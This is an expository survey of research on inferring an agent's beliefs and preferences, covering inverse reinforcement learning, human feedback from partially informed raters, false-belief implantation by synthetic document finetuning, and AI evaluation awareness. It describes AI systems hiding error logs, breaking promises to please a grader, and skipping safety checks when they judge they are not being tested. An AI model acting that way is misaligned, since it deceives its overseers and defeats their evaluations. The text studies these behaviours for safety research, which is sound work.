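Both models fit the training data, including how often each treatment works at each level of blood pressure. They differ in what they imply about patients whose blood pressure the drug has changed. If the AI learned the second model, it will give treatment A, which helps one patient in five, instead of treatment B, which would help four in five. A doctor who saw only these choices might conclude that the AI no longer wanted its patients to recover, although its goal has not changed.

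Bellot and colleagues calculate how far an observer can narrow down the AI's beliefs before the drug is introduced. An observer can sometimes rule out a choice, and this is easier if the new condition was already common in training. In this example, the AI might believe that treatment B is anything from 40 percentage points worse than treatment A to 80 points better, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

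## Learning a reward from a person with false beliefs

The last examples were about people inferring a machine's beliefs and goals from its behaviour, but machines can also make such inferences about people. Designers often can't write down exactly what they want, so they have a system watch someone act and infer the rewards that person is pursuing, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. The system uses an assumed rule for how a person's rewards lead to their actions, and looks for rewards that would produce the actions it observed. If that rule is wrong about what the person believes, the system can infer a reward that makes their mistakes look intentional.

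### A bridge that looks more dangerous than it is

Suppose a person can take a shortcut over an old bridge. To them, a safe crossing is worth 5, a collapse is worth −100, and staying away is worth 0. The true chance of a collapse is 1%, so the expected value of crossing is 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 100 = 3.95. But the person thinks the chance is 10%, so they calculate the expected value as 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5 and stay away.

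A machine that knows the true figure watches this and assumes the person knows it too. At a 1% risk, a loss of 100 is too small to explain the refusal. The machine can explain it by scoring a collapse at −1000 and a safe crossing at 4.55, which makes crossing worth −5.5 at the true odds. Each score is the person's utility multiplied by the ratio of the person's probability to the true one, which is 10 for a collapse and about 0.91 for a safe crossing. Designers in the earlier examples used such factors to cancel an agent's error, but here they preserve the person's error in the learned scores.

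| | Value of crossing to the person | Value of crossing to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Before any news | −5.5, stays away | −5.5, stays away |
| After an inspection that favours soundness 19 to 1 | 4.39, crosses | 4.01, crosses |
| After someone tells the person the true figure | 3.95, crosses | −5.5, stays away |

The inspection lowers the person's probability of a collapse from 10% to 0.6%, and the machine's from 1% to 0.05%. Both now cross, because a correction made hypothesis by hypothesis still holds after evidence that they interpret the same way. Both would change their minds once the evidence favours soundness by more than about 2.2 to 1.

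Learning the true figure corrects the person's mistake. The machine already had the figure, but its reward contains a copy of the mistake that no fact about the bridge can correct. This copy will also affect the machine's choices about other bridges. A well-informed person with the same values would use any bridge with less than a 4.8% chance of collapse, whereas the machine avoids any bridge with a chance above 0.45%.

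An incorrectly inferred reward may not matter if the machine only has to imitate the person. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that an inferred reward can be useful for imitation without matching anyone's real intentions. But a machine that acts on the person's behalf will use its more accurate information about the bridge to pursue the wrong thing.

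### How wrong the inferred reward can be

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the three rules that most learners use to connect rewards with behaviour. Under the simplest, people always take the best act. Under Boltzmann rationality, they usually do, but make more mistakes when the options are close in value. The probability of an act is then proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the act's value and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Under maximal causal entropy, people maximise reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

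With β at 0.2, the person at the bridge crosses on 25% of days. A learner that knows β can infer from this frequency that crossing is worth 5.5 less than staying away. In principle, frequencies could also reveal the machine's mistake. After the inspection, the person crosses on 70.6% of days, while the machine's scores predict 69.0%. But distinguishing these two rates would take several thousand days of observation.

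Skalse and Abate prove that a learner using the Boltzmann rule will still rank all policies correctly if it is wrong about β, because a wrong β only changes the scale of the rewards. They also prove that this is the only error in the rule that never affects the ranking. A learner that only needs to find the best policy can tolerate other errors too, as long as the person takes the best action most often and every other action sometimes.

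Errors about beliefs are different because many rewards fit the same behaviour. If the learner assumes a 1% risk of collapse, it can assign any scores to a safe crossing and a collapse, as long as their average, weighted by those odds, is −5.5.

| Score for a safe crossing | Score for a collapse | Value of crossing at 1% risk | Value of crossing at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.55 | −1000 | −5.5 | −95.9 |
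| −5.5 | −5.5 | −5.5 | −5.5 |
| −6.57 | 100 | −5.5 | 4.1 |

These scores describe someone terrified of a collapse, someone who just dislikes the bridge, and someone who hopes it will collapse. All three would behave the same way at a 1% risk, but the last would cross at 10%. Skalse and Abate use the term S′-redistribution for moving reward between the possible results of an act without changing its average.

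Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use this freedom to prove a general result. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 (they rank all policies the same way) to 1 (they rank them in opposite ways). Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. A learner is ε-robust to an error if, among other conditions, every reward it could infer despite the error is within ε of the true one. Let τ₁ be the probabilities the learner assumes for the results of each act, and τ₂ the probabilities the person acts on. By their Theorem 5, the learner is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5 if τ₁ and τ₂ differ at all and the rule connecting rewards to behaviour is unaffected by S′-redistribution. All three standard rules meet this last condition. The same result holds for an error in the discount rate,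 which measures how much less the person values later rewards.

One of the paper's examples is a grid where the floor may be slippery. On a slippery floor, someone who tries to move right is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these results, and another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1, so if a person thinks the floor is slippery, nobody can tell from their behaviour which of the two reward functions they have. If the floor is actually dry, they will always go straight right, which earns 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

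Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper suggested that a learner with slightly wrong probabilities would presumably infer a reward similar to the true one. Theorem 5 shows that this isn't guaranteed, but it describes the worst case, so one bad pair of reward functions is enough to break the guarantee. Suppose the learner assumes a 1% risk and the person believes 1.1%. To infer a reward that makes crossing worth 5.5 at the person's odds instead of −5.5, the learner would have to score a collapse 11,000 points above a safe crossing. A learner that kept all its scores between −1000 and 1000 couldn't make this mistake. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, though the restriction must not exclude the true reward.

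The bridge case doesn't depend on such extreme possibilities, because the person's beliefs are wrong by a factor of ten. According to Skalse and Abate, a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues found in experiments that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that better models reduce them. So improving a learner's account of what people believe is probably worthwhile, even if it will never be perfect.

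Even if the assumptions about the person's beliefs are correct, the inferred reward isn't necessarily safe to use elsewhere. If the person really believed the risk was 1%, all the scores in the table would still fit. But only someone with the first of the three sets of scores would cross a bridge that couldn't collapse.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle the question

The machine at the bridge went wrong by taking the person's beliefs for granted. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that a machine cannot infer both beliefs and rewards from behaviour without further assumptions. The paper defines a planner as whatever turns a person's rewards into behaviour, including any false beliefs and biases. The learner sees only the behaviour and has to split it into a planner and a reward. Theorem 1 states that for every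 policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof is trivial, since p can be a planner that produces π whatever the reward is.

All of the following accounts fit the person who stays off the bridge.

| How the person chooses | What the person wants | What a helper who knows the true risk should do |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best act, believing the risk is 10% | Safe crossing 5, collapse −100 | Help them cross |
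| Picks the best act, believing the risk is 1% | Safe crossing 4.55, collapse −1000 | Keep them off |
| Stays away whatever they want | Nothing | Anything |
| Picks the act with the highest immediate reward | Staying away 1, crossing 0 | Keep them off |
| Picks the worst act, believing the risk is 10% | Safe crossing −5, collapse 100 | Keep them off |

Observing the person more doesn't solve this problem, because the theorem holds even if the learner knows what the person would do in every situation. If the person crosses after hearing the true figure, they may have corrected a belief, or they may just enjoy following advice.

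Scientists usually choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward. Any program that describes a pair fitting the behaviour can also generate the behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines can turn that behaviour into a degenerate pair, such as a planner that always produces it and a reward of zero. The program for the degenerate pair is therefore never much longer than the program for the simplest pair that fits. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a few lines, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person who is fairly good at pursuing their goals from one who has the opposite goals and is equally bad at pursuing them.

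How many lines count as "a few" depends on the programming language, so Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a reasonable one. They also conjecture that the account a sensible person would give is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. One of their arguments concerns anchoring, where irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for something. A full account would have to explain, for example, why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed account is a problem because it is about as short as the sensible one.

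Choosing the wrong account could lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a machine does, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

People do manage to judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what is reasonable that don't come from observing behaviour. They suggest looking for a small set that would let a machine infer the rest. Assuming that people maximise expected utility isn't enough, because the first two accounts in the table both make that assumption. The ambiguity between probability and utility that Savage's critics described remains.

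### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

If the learner assumes that the person maximises expected utility with some noise, it can use Bayes' rule to compare combinations of beliefs and rewards. Suppose the learner considers only the first two accounts in the table and thinks them equally likely. Both predict that the person will cross on 25% of days, so watching the person avoid the bridge favours neither. If the person then hears that the true risk is 1%, the first account predicts that they will cross on 69% of days, and the second still predicts 25%. Three crossings in a row would favour the first account by about 21 to 1. The learner can distinguish a false belief from a strong fear by telling the person the true risk, but only if it can assume that the person believes what they hear and doesn't cross for some other reason.

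Some work on joint inference makes the problem easier by ruling out false beliefs. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula that covers a person's goal and their whole history of beliefs, but then assumes that the person knows the environment perfectly, so the observer only has to infer the goal and the state of the world. *MMToM-QA* (2024), a set of test questions for AI systems, does include false beliefs. One type of question, for instance, is whether a person about to open a container thinks a certain object is inside, and in some cases the object isn't there. But each question about a belief supposes a goal, and the questions about goals depend on what the person believes.

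In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) first watch a person do tasks with known rewards and infer what the person believes about how their actions affect the world. They then use these beliefs to infer what the person wants in other tasks.

In the bridge example, the learner could watch the person play a game in which they send a cart across. A safe crossing scores 5 points, and the learner varies the penalty for losing the cart. A player who thinks the bridge has a 10% chance of collapse will stop sending the cart once the penalty exceeds 45 points, because 0.1 × 45 = 0.9 × 5. A player who thinks the chance is 1% will keep going until the penalty exceeds 495. If the player stops at 45, the learner can infer that the person refuses to cross because they see a 10% risk of a loss of about 100. This works only if the player values the points exactly as the rules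 specify and has the same beliefs in the game as on the real bridge.

A single task often isn't enough, because the learner could explain anything the person did by supposing they expected every act to lead straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals. In some experiments they also assume that any result the person expects from an action is one that some action could really produce. They assume throughout that the person's beliefs stay fixed while the learner is watching, so the method wouldn't work for someone who was still learning about the bridge.

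Reddy and colleagues say that their method could in principle work without known rewards, but that this usually makes it too difficult to find the right beliefs. In a simulated grid world, a method that inferred beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than theirs. Their method recovered accurate rewards, but a standard learner that assumed the simulated person had correct beliefs did not.

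In another test of the method, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. The players often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity. The learner adjusted seven settings of the game's physics until the players' actions made as much sense as possible, and settled on a slower game than the real one. An assistant program then worked out where each player was trying to go under the slower physics, and chose the action that would get them there in the real game. With this help, the players landed successfully much more often and crashed less. Asked to rate from 1 to 7 whether the game carried out their intended actions, they gave an average of 5.25 with the assistant and 2.75 without it.

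These results show that the inferred beliefs were useful, but nobody could check them against what the players believed. The assistant also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which may have made the game easier whatever the players thought about gravity. Reddy and colleagues also say that people may understand how something works but plan with a simpler model because it takes less effort. Their behaviour would then look as if it came from a false belief, but telling them the truth wouldn't change it.

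### Raters who see only part of what happened

Many developers of language models learn rewards from people's judgements rather than from people's actions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they show people two samples of a model's behaviour, ask which is better, and use the answers to train a reward model, a function that scores behaviour. They then train the language model to get high scores. A rater's false beliefs can affect the learned reward here too.

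Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study raters who see only part of what an AI system did. They assume that a rater who sees an observation o forms a belief B(s|o) about what actually happened, s, and judges the observation by its expected value:

Σ B(s|o) × G(s)

Here G(s) is how good the rater would consider s if they knew about it. The rater usually prefers the observation with the higher expected value but sometimes makes mistakes, as in the Boltzmann rule. The standard training method does not account for the difference between what raters see and what happened. Lang and colleagues prove that when the course of events fully determines the observation, this method favours the policy whose behaviour looks best to the rater, given the rater's beliefs.

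In the paper's main example, an assistant that installs software can hide its error messages. If the rater sees no error, the assistant may have left the computer alone, or it may have failed and hidden the evidence. Suppose leaving the computer alone is worth 0, an open failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. A rater who sees a clean log thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant is hiding a failure, so they value the log at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. An assistant that has failed therefore gets a higher rating by hiding the failure (−0.6) than by reporting it (−5).

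Even if the 10% figure was accurate when training began, it becomes less accurate as the assistant learns to hide its failures. Lang and colleagues note that the problem would disappear if raters knew exactly what policy the assistant was following and reasoned perfectly about it, but consider this unrealistic. They define two types of bad behaviour that can result from partial views. Deceptive inflation is when the system makes its work look better than it is, and overjustification is when it gives up real value to make a good impression, for example by filling the log with unnecessary detail. They prove that, in their setting, a policy that looks best to the rater but isn't the best must do at least one of these.

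If the designers know what the rater believes, they can interpret the ratings correctly, but they still may not be able to recover the rater's values. The clean log's rating of −0.6 gives them one equation with two unknowns, the value of an untouched computer and the value of a hidden failure. Values of 0 and −6 fit the rating, but so do 1 and −15. Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the "ambiguity" and show that it can lead to arbitrarily bad policies, though in some cases it vanishes.

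Another kind of observation can provide the missing equation. Suppose some clean logs also show heavy disk activity, and the rater thinks each of these has a 50% chance of hiding a failure and values it at −3. Together, the two ratings imply that an untouched computer is worth 0 and a hidden failure is worth −6. The rater can be wrong about both logs, as long as the designers know what the rater believes and the rater's values are the same for both.

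Lang and Forré (2025) make this idea more realistic in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They suppose that raters think in terms of features, such as "the robot grasped the ball", because people don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events. The rater believes that each feature is present to some degree, and the rating is the sum of these degrees, each multiplied by how much the rater likes that feature. In an early experiment by other researchers, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of it. If the designers had known that the raters thought they saw a grasp, they could have credited the approval to grasping and rewarded that.

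Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if weighted sums of the rater's beliefs about the available observations can reproduce every combination of features that can really occur. The two logs meet this condition for the untouched computer and the hidden failure. If the designers could use only logs that left the rater 90% sure that the computer was untouched, more ratings wouldn't remove the ambiguity.

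Designers don't know which features raters use or how strong each belief is. Lang and Forré therefore show that a richer model can replace the exact one, provided it can express every set of values and ratings that the exact model allows and leaves no ambiguity itself. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, hoping that each feature people care about corresponds to some weighted sum of these representations. The proposal is theoretical, and it requires the AI model to represent what a rater would believe after seeing the observation, which may differ from what the AI model represents as true.

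## Language models: training in beliefs and training in preferences

The designers of the CoinRun agent had no way to tell it where the coin was. A language model reads text, so its designers can try to correct a wrong belief directly. If they could replace the model's probabilities q with their own p, they wouldn't need to multiply any utility by p/q. But this helps only if the model keeps the new belief when it sees new evidence, and if the training doesn't change its preferences.

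Researchers in this field use "believe" in a limited sense. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) uses it to mean only that a model behaves as if it believed a claim.

### Documents that take a claim for granted

The main method is synthetic document finetuning, which continues a finished model's training on documents written by another model. Wang and colleagues described a procedure for it in 2025. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues built on that procedure and tested how deep the resulting beliefs go.

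Suppose the researchers want to make a model believe that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They start with several paragraphs about a world where 450°F is normal, including reasons for this and some of its consequences. A language model then lists types of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It generates ideas for each type, then writes and revises the documents, which treat 450°F as common knowledge.

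The researchers mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train the model to predict the text piece by piece, as in its original training. Each synthetic document begins with a short tag, which the model doesn't learn to predict. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tends to bring up the claim in answers to unrelated questions. Writing the documents for one claim costs about $80, or $16 with a cheaper model.

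Like reweighted training, this method changes what a system learns by changing how often something appears in its training data. A model typically acquires a belief after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. When Slocum and colleagues wrote the same number of documents from more varied instructions, the model's answers to direct questions changed little, but it used the claim much more often in indirectly related tasks.

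The model doesn't seem to treat the documents as evidence. It learned as much from documents that cited invented institutions as from documents that cited real ones. Slocum and colleagues began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. This weakened only the most absurd beliefs, although the model could easily recognise the documents as false when asked. Designers who use this method are therefore setting the model's prior without needing to give it convincing evidence.

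### Which claims take hold

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. They sorted the claims by how plausible they were initially.

| Kind of claim | Example | Under challenge | Can a classifier reading the network pick it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly holds | No |
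| False version of an earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly holds | Not in three cases out of five |
| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly holds | Usually |
| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often fails | Usually |

To see whether a belief generalised, they set tasks where the claim mattered but the question didn't mention it. They asked the model trained on the cake documents to write code for a smart oven, advise on safety in a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Except for the blatant falsehoods, models trained on documents mostly relied on the false claim in these tasks. So did models given the claim only in their standing instructions. A technique that edits individual facts inside the network mostly failed.

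Models kept a claim more firmly when they had been trained on documents containing it than when it was only in their instructions. When the researchers warned the models that they had learned something false and should reason from first principles, the models with the claim in their instructions often dropped it. The models trained on documents hardly changed their answers, and they usually kept defending the claim through a four-turn argument with another model. Longer reasoning didn't help much either. In tests on a second model, the model changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

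The classifiers in the last column of the table are simple programs that read the network's internal activity and learn to separate true statements from false ones. An ordinary classifier labelled most of the implanted claims true, but it did the same when a claim was only in the instructions. Slocum and colleagues therefore trained a stricter one on a smaller model, using 20 false and 20 true implanted claims, plus 20 that nobody had implanted. They trained it on 59 topics and tested it on the remaining one. It identified most of the false claims. However, the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the classifier may have detected traces of these, so the result doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the claims.

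The probability the original model gave to a false claim predicted well whether training would succeed, explaining about 60% of the variation on most tests. The blatant falsehoods also produced inconsistent beliefs. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems and to estimate the chances of finding planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false. No single probability fits both responses, just as none fitted the bets of Mr. Smith, who would become cautious if widowed.

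In another test, Slocum and colleagues told an unmodified model to pretend that a claim was true, and compared it with a model trained on documents. Both models repeated the claim when asked ordinary questions. But when a wrong answer would cause real harm, the model told to pretend abandoned technical falsehoods and false versions of events much more often than the trained model did. A model that is averse to harm and believes the claim has no reason to abandon it. The training therefore seems to have changed the model's beliefs without removing its aversion to harm, as a designer would need it to.

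### Contrary evidence from a search

A model may keep an implanted belief when someone argues against it but abandon the belief after seeing contrary search results. Slocum and colleagues made it appear that the model had searched the web and found a detailed account of the truth, which greatly reduced its belief in the false claim. They also gave the unmodified model a search result supporting the falsehood, and for most kinds of claim its belief in the falsehood rose by about as much.

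So the model seems to give great weight to whatever a search returns, and the search result probably didn't revive a buried true belief. In terms of the coin example, its designers had changed its prior but not its likelihoods, which make a single detailed page very strong evidence. A false belief about cakes might last in a model that only talks to people, but a model that can look up recipes will soon read that cakes bake at 350°F.

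Sutradhar and Roger tried to make beliefs easier to change. They trained one model on documents about many false claims, with each document preceded by its claim in a special tag, so that the model would later act on any claim in the tag. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the claim and didn't mention the tag as its source. On simple questions about claims it hadn't trained on, the share of answers that met this standard rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. But these beliefs were weaker than those from separate training on each claim, especially when a user twice told the model that it was wrong.

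Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for acting on the claim without mentioning the tag. This raised the measured rate of belief further, but they warn that the model may only have learned to stop naming its source. A designer who trains a model directly on a test of belief can no longer rely on that test to measure what the model believes.

Implanting one belief can also affect others, as Armstrong feared when he argued against giving an AI false beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger found that training a model separately on a single false claim damaged its ability to tell real places and things from invented ones. The model that learned to read claims from the tag kept most of this ability.

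### Utilities that fit a model's choices

Changing a model's utility presupposes that it has one. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for utilities in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would count as indifferent.

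They then looked for the utilities that best explained the answers. They assumed that an outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next around an average μ, with a standard deviation σ. The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the averages are one unit apart and both standard deviations are 1, the model will choose the better outcome 76% of the time.

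Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were cycles, where the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, compared with 25% for random answers. The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The fitted utilities therefore predict most of these answers but leave many unexplained.

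Some of the gambles had no stated probabilities. For example, the utility of "a Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was close to the average utility of victories by individual candidates, weighted by their chances. This is Jeffrey's formula for the value of a proposition, so it has the ambiguity that Bolker described. Suppose a victory by candidate A is worth 10, a victory by B is worth 0, and the news that one of them has won is worth 6. Then A must have a 60% chance of being the winner. Utilities of 5, 0 and 3.75 give the same ranking but make A's chance 75%. To choose between these accounts, an observer needs either gambles whose stated probabilities the model takes at face value or an assumption about the noise in its answers.

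The wording of the questions makes it hard to separate values from beliefs. Mazeika and colleagues described the options as observations and asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer. A model could therefore dislike an outcome because of what else it would suggest about the world. In their best-known result, OpenAI's GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that such a model may deny this preference if asked directly. The fitted exchange rate could reflect how much the model values people in each country, but it could also reflect what the model infers from a short report about them.

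Mazeika and colleagues found evidence that beliefs about causes affect the fitted utilities. They described situations that could lead to good or bad results, such as one with a 70% chance of the good result and another with a 20% chance. Larger models tended to value each situation by its likely results. When the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, the pattern disappeared. The models may have rejected the numbers in favour of their own beliefs. If so, a designer can't assume that models accept probabilities just because a prompt states them.

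### Asking for a probability and a decision separately

A single decision fits many combinations of belief and utility, so several studies also elicit the model's belief. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) gives a model the same clinical evidence twice, once to choose an action and once to state the probability that the patient has the condition. It then uses the choices and stated probabilities to infer how the model weighs each kind of error. If a model chooses treatment whenever it reports a probability above 20%, its choices suggest that it weighs a missed case four times as heavily as unnecessary treatment.

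This depends on the agent basing its decision on the probability it states. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a way to check. If the evidence affects an agent's decision only through its belief, then once we know the belief, we can't learn anything more about the truth from the decision.

Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of disease for each of 1,000 patients, and 300 of them are ill. Half of the 400 patients it treats are ill, compared with one in six of the 600 it leaves untreated, so its decisions contain information that the stated 30% leaves out. No utility function can reconcile the decisions with that belief, and random mistakes wouldn't explain the difference either, because they would be unrelated to who is ill. Comparing illness rates in this way tests only whether a model's words and actions could come from the same belief, so a model can pass the test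 and still be wrong about the probabilities.

*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) tries to make a model's decisions consistent with the probabilities it states. It asks the model for a probability five times, in prompts that mention no actions or payoffs, and averages the answers. It then presents decisions in which acting is worthwhile only if the probability is above a known threshold. For example, paying 100 to avoid a possible loss of 500 is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 20%. The same threshold can be presented as an insurance policy, a bet or a statement that one error is four times as bad as another, and a coherent model should make the same decision in each case.

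### Beliefs that change preferences

Implanting a claim about the model itself often changes its preferences, even though implanting a claim about cakes may not. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents discussing whether Claude, Anthropic's language model, tends to cheat to obtain rewards. The documents contained no examples of cheating, but in these preliminary experiments, training on them could make a model cheat more or less often. The model may have learned a fact about its own character and acted accordingly, in which case the researchers changed its behaviour by changing what looks like a belief.

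In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) use a similar effect deliberately. Before training a model to behave well, they train it on synthetic documents about its specification, a statement of how its developers want it to behave. Two models then given the same training in good behaviour can end up with different values if their documents described different specifications. A designer who trains a model on examples of good choices therefore can't know which preference it will learn without considering what it already believes about its purpose.

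Training a model on opinions also affects its behaviour on other subjects. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training on liberal or conservative conversations shifted a model's views, though the shift was weaker on less closely related questions. The training still affected the model's behaviour in a separate test for gender bias.

Mazeika and colleagues tried to change preferences more directly by rewriting a model's utilities to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, with members based on US census data. This reduced the model's political bias, including in situations outside the training set, but it doesn't show whether the training changed the model's values or its beliefs about what people want it to say.

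### Whether the model thinks it is in a test

A model's belief about whether it is in a test is especially important, because reward training doesn't directly control it. Suppose a coding assistant can save time by skipping a safety check. One version of the assistant dislikes skipping checks, and values doing so at −5 in any situation. Another version gains 10 if it skips a check in real use, but loses 90 if it does so in a test, perhaps because its developers would retrain it. If t is the probability it gives to being in a test, skipping the check is worth

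10 × (1 − t) − 90 × t = 10 − 100t

It therefore keeps the check whenever t is above 10%. Suppose both versions start with t at 90% and then see evidence that is more likely in real use than in a test.

| How strongly the evidence favours real use | Probability of being in a test | Dislikes skipping checks | Fears tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 90% | Keeps the check | Keeps the check |
| 10 to 1 | 47% | Keeps the check | Keeps the check |
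| 100 to 1 | 8% | Keeps the check | Skips the check |

The versions behave alike until the evidence favours real use by more than 81 to 1. Seven independent signs, each twice as likely in real use as in a test, would be enough to pass that threshold. The designer could raise the threshold to 891 to 1 by making the second version start with odds of 99 to 1 that it was in a test, or by raising its loss in a test from 90 to 990. It would then take ten such signs. Neither change would make the assistant behave well in long use, but giving it a dislike of skipping checks would work however much evidence it saw.

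A 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues, which Sutradhar and Roger cite, reports that large language models often recognise evaluations. Later work by Hua and colleagues tries to steer such models into acting as if they were in real use, so that researchers can see what they would do. Sutradhar and Roger tried to do the same by putting claims about the model's situation in their special tag. In scenarios designed to tempt the model to misbehave, the tag didn't clearly work better than putting the same text in the ordinary instructions or rewriting the scenario, possibly in part because their small models already tended to act as if they believed the scenario. Sutradhar and Roger don't say that the model believed these claims, since it may only have been playing along.

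Experiments on a closely related belief have produced clearer results. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores their work. They trained two copies of the same model on documents making opposite claims. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

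| Stage of training | Promise broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

These were versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that focused on capabilities, with no safety training. The two copies differed only in what they had learned about the grader and the leadership, so the gap between them must come from those beliefs. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as reward training continued. Turner had left open whether reward training a language model would make it pursue reward. In this run, at least, later versions seem to have given much more weight to their beliefs about what the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, that others had trained to cheat on tests. On average, beliefs about the grader shifted the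 behaviour of these versions by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

Højmark and colleagues used documents instead of stating the grader's preferences directly because a model might recognise such a statement as a test. In one of their examples, a model said it would follow the users' preferences because graders would reward that. In another, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and users as a test and wrote the code the users would prefer. An observer who saw only the code might conclude that the model cared about the users.

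Reading the model's reasoning only partly helps to detect this behaviour. On tests aimed at it, the o3 versions mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to please the grader in 39–42%.

False documents may also make later experiments harder. The more often developers plant false claims about a model's situation, the more reason later models have to doubt true ones. Signs of real use that were once good evidence would become weak evidence if the model knew that researchers routinely fake them.

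### What a designer can correct

Designers can correct the belief itself when the claim is isolated and reasonably plausible. This is easier when the claim is true, because the model's searches will tend to support it. To implant a false belief, such as that the model is always being tested, designers must also control what the model reads later. Even then, strong evidence can reverse the model's answers within a single conversation.

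If designers can't change the belief, they can still apply the correction factor to the payoffs in the prompt. Suppose a model can pay 100 to avoid a possible loss of 500. The model assigns the loss a probability of 30%, but the designer thinks 10% is right. The model will pay, since 0.3 × 500 is more than 100, while the designer wouldn't. Multiplying the payoffs in each state by that state's correction factor has the same effect on this decision as describing the loss as 204 instead of 500. The expected loss is then about 61, so the model doesn't pay.

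If new evidence doubles the odds of the loss, the designer's probability rises to 18% and the model's to 46%, and both still decline to pay. If it quadruples the odds instead, their probabilities rise to 31% and 63%, and both pay. The designer could also ask the model only for its probability and make the decision outside the model, using a threshold of 49% instead of 20%. Changing the payoffs works only if the model accepts them as stated and acts on the probabilities it reports. Both methods also work only if the model's prior is its only error. If the model also gives too much weight to search results, one search could make either method fail.

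Most of what developers want from a language model has no table of payoffs. If they reward honest behaviour and the model becomes more honest, the cause could be a preference for honesty or a belief that graders reward it. A model with a preference for honesty would stay honest after learning that its grader had changed. By contrast, whether the later version of o3 kept its promise depended mostly on what it had learned about the grader.
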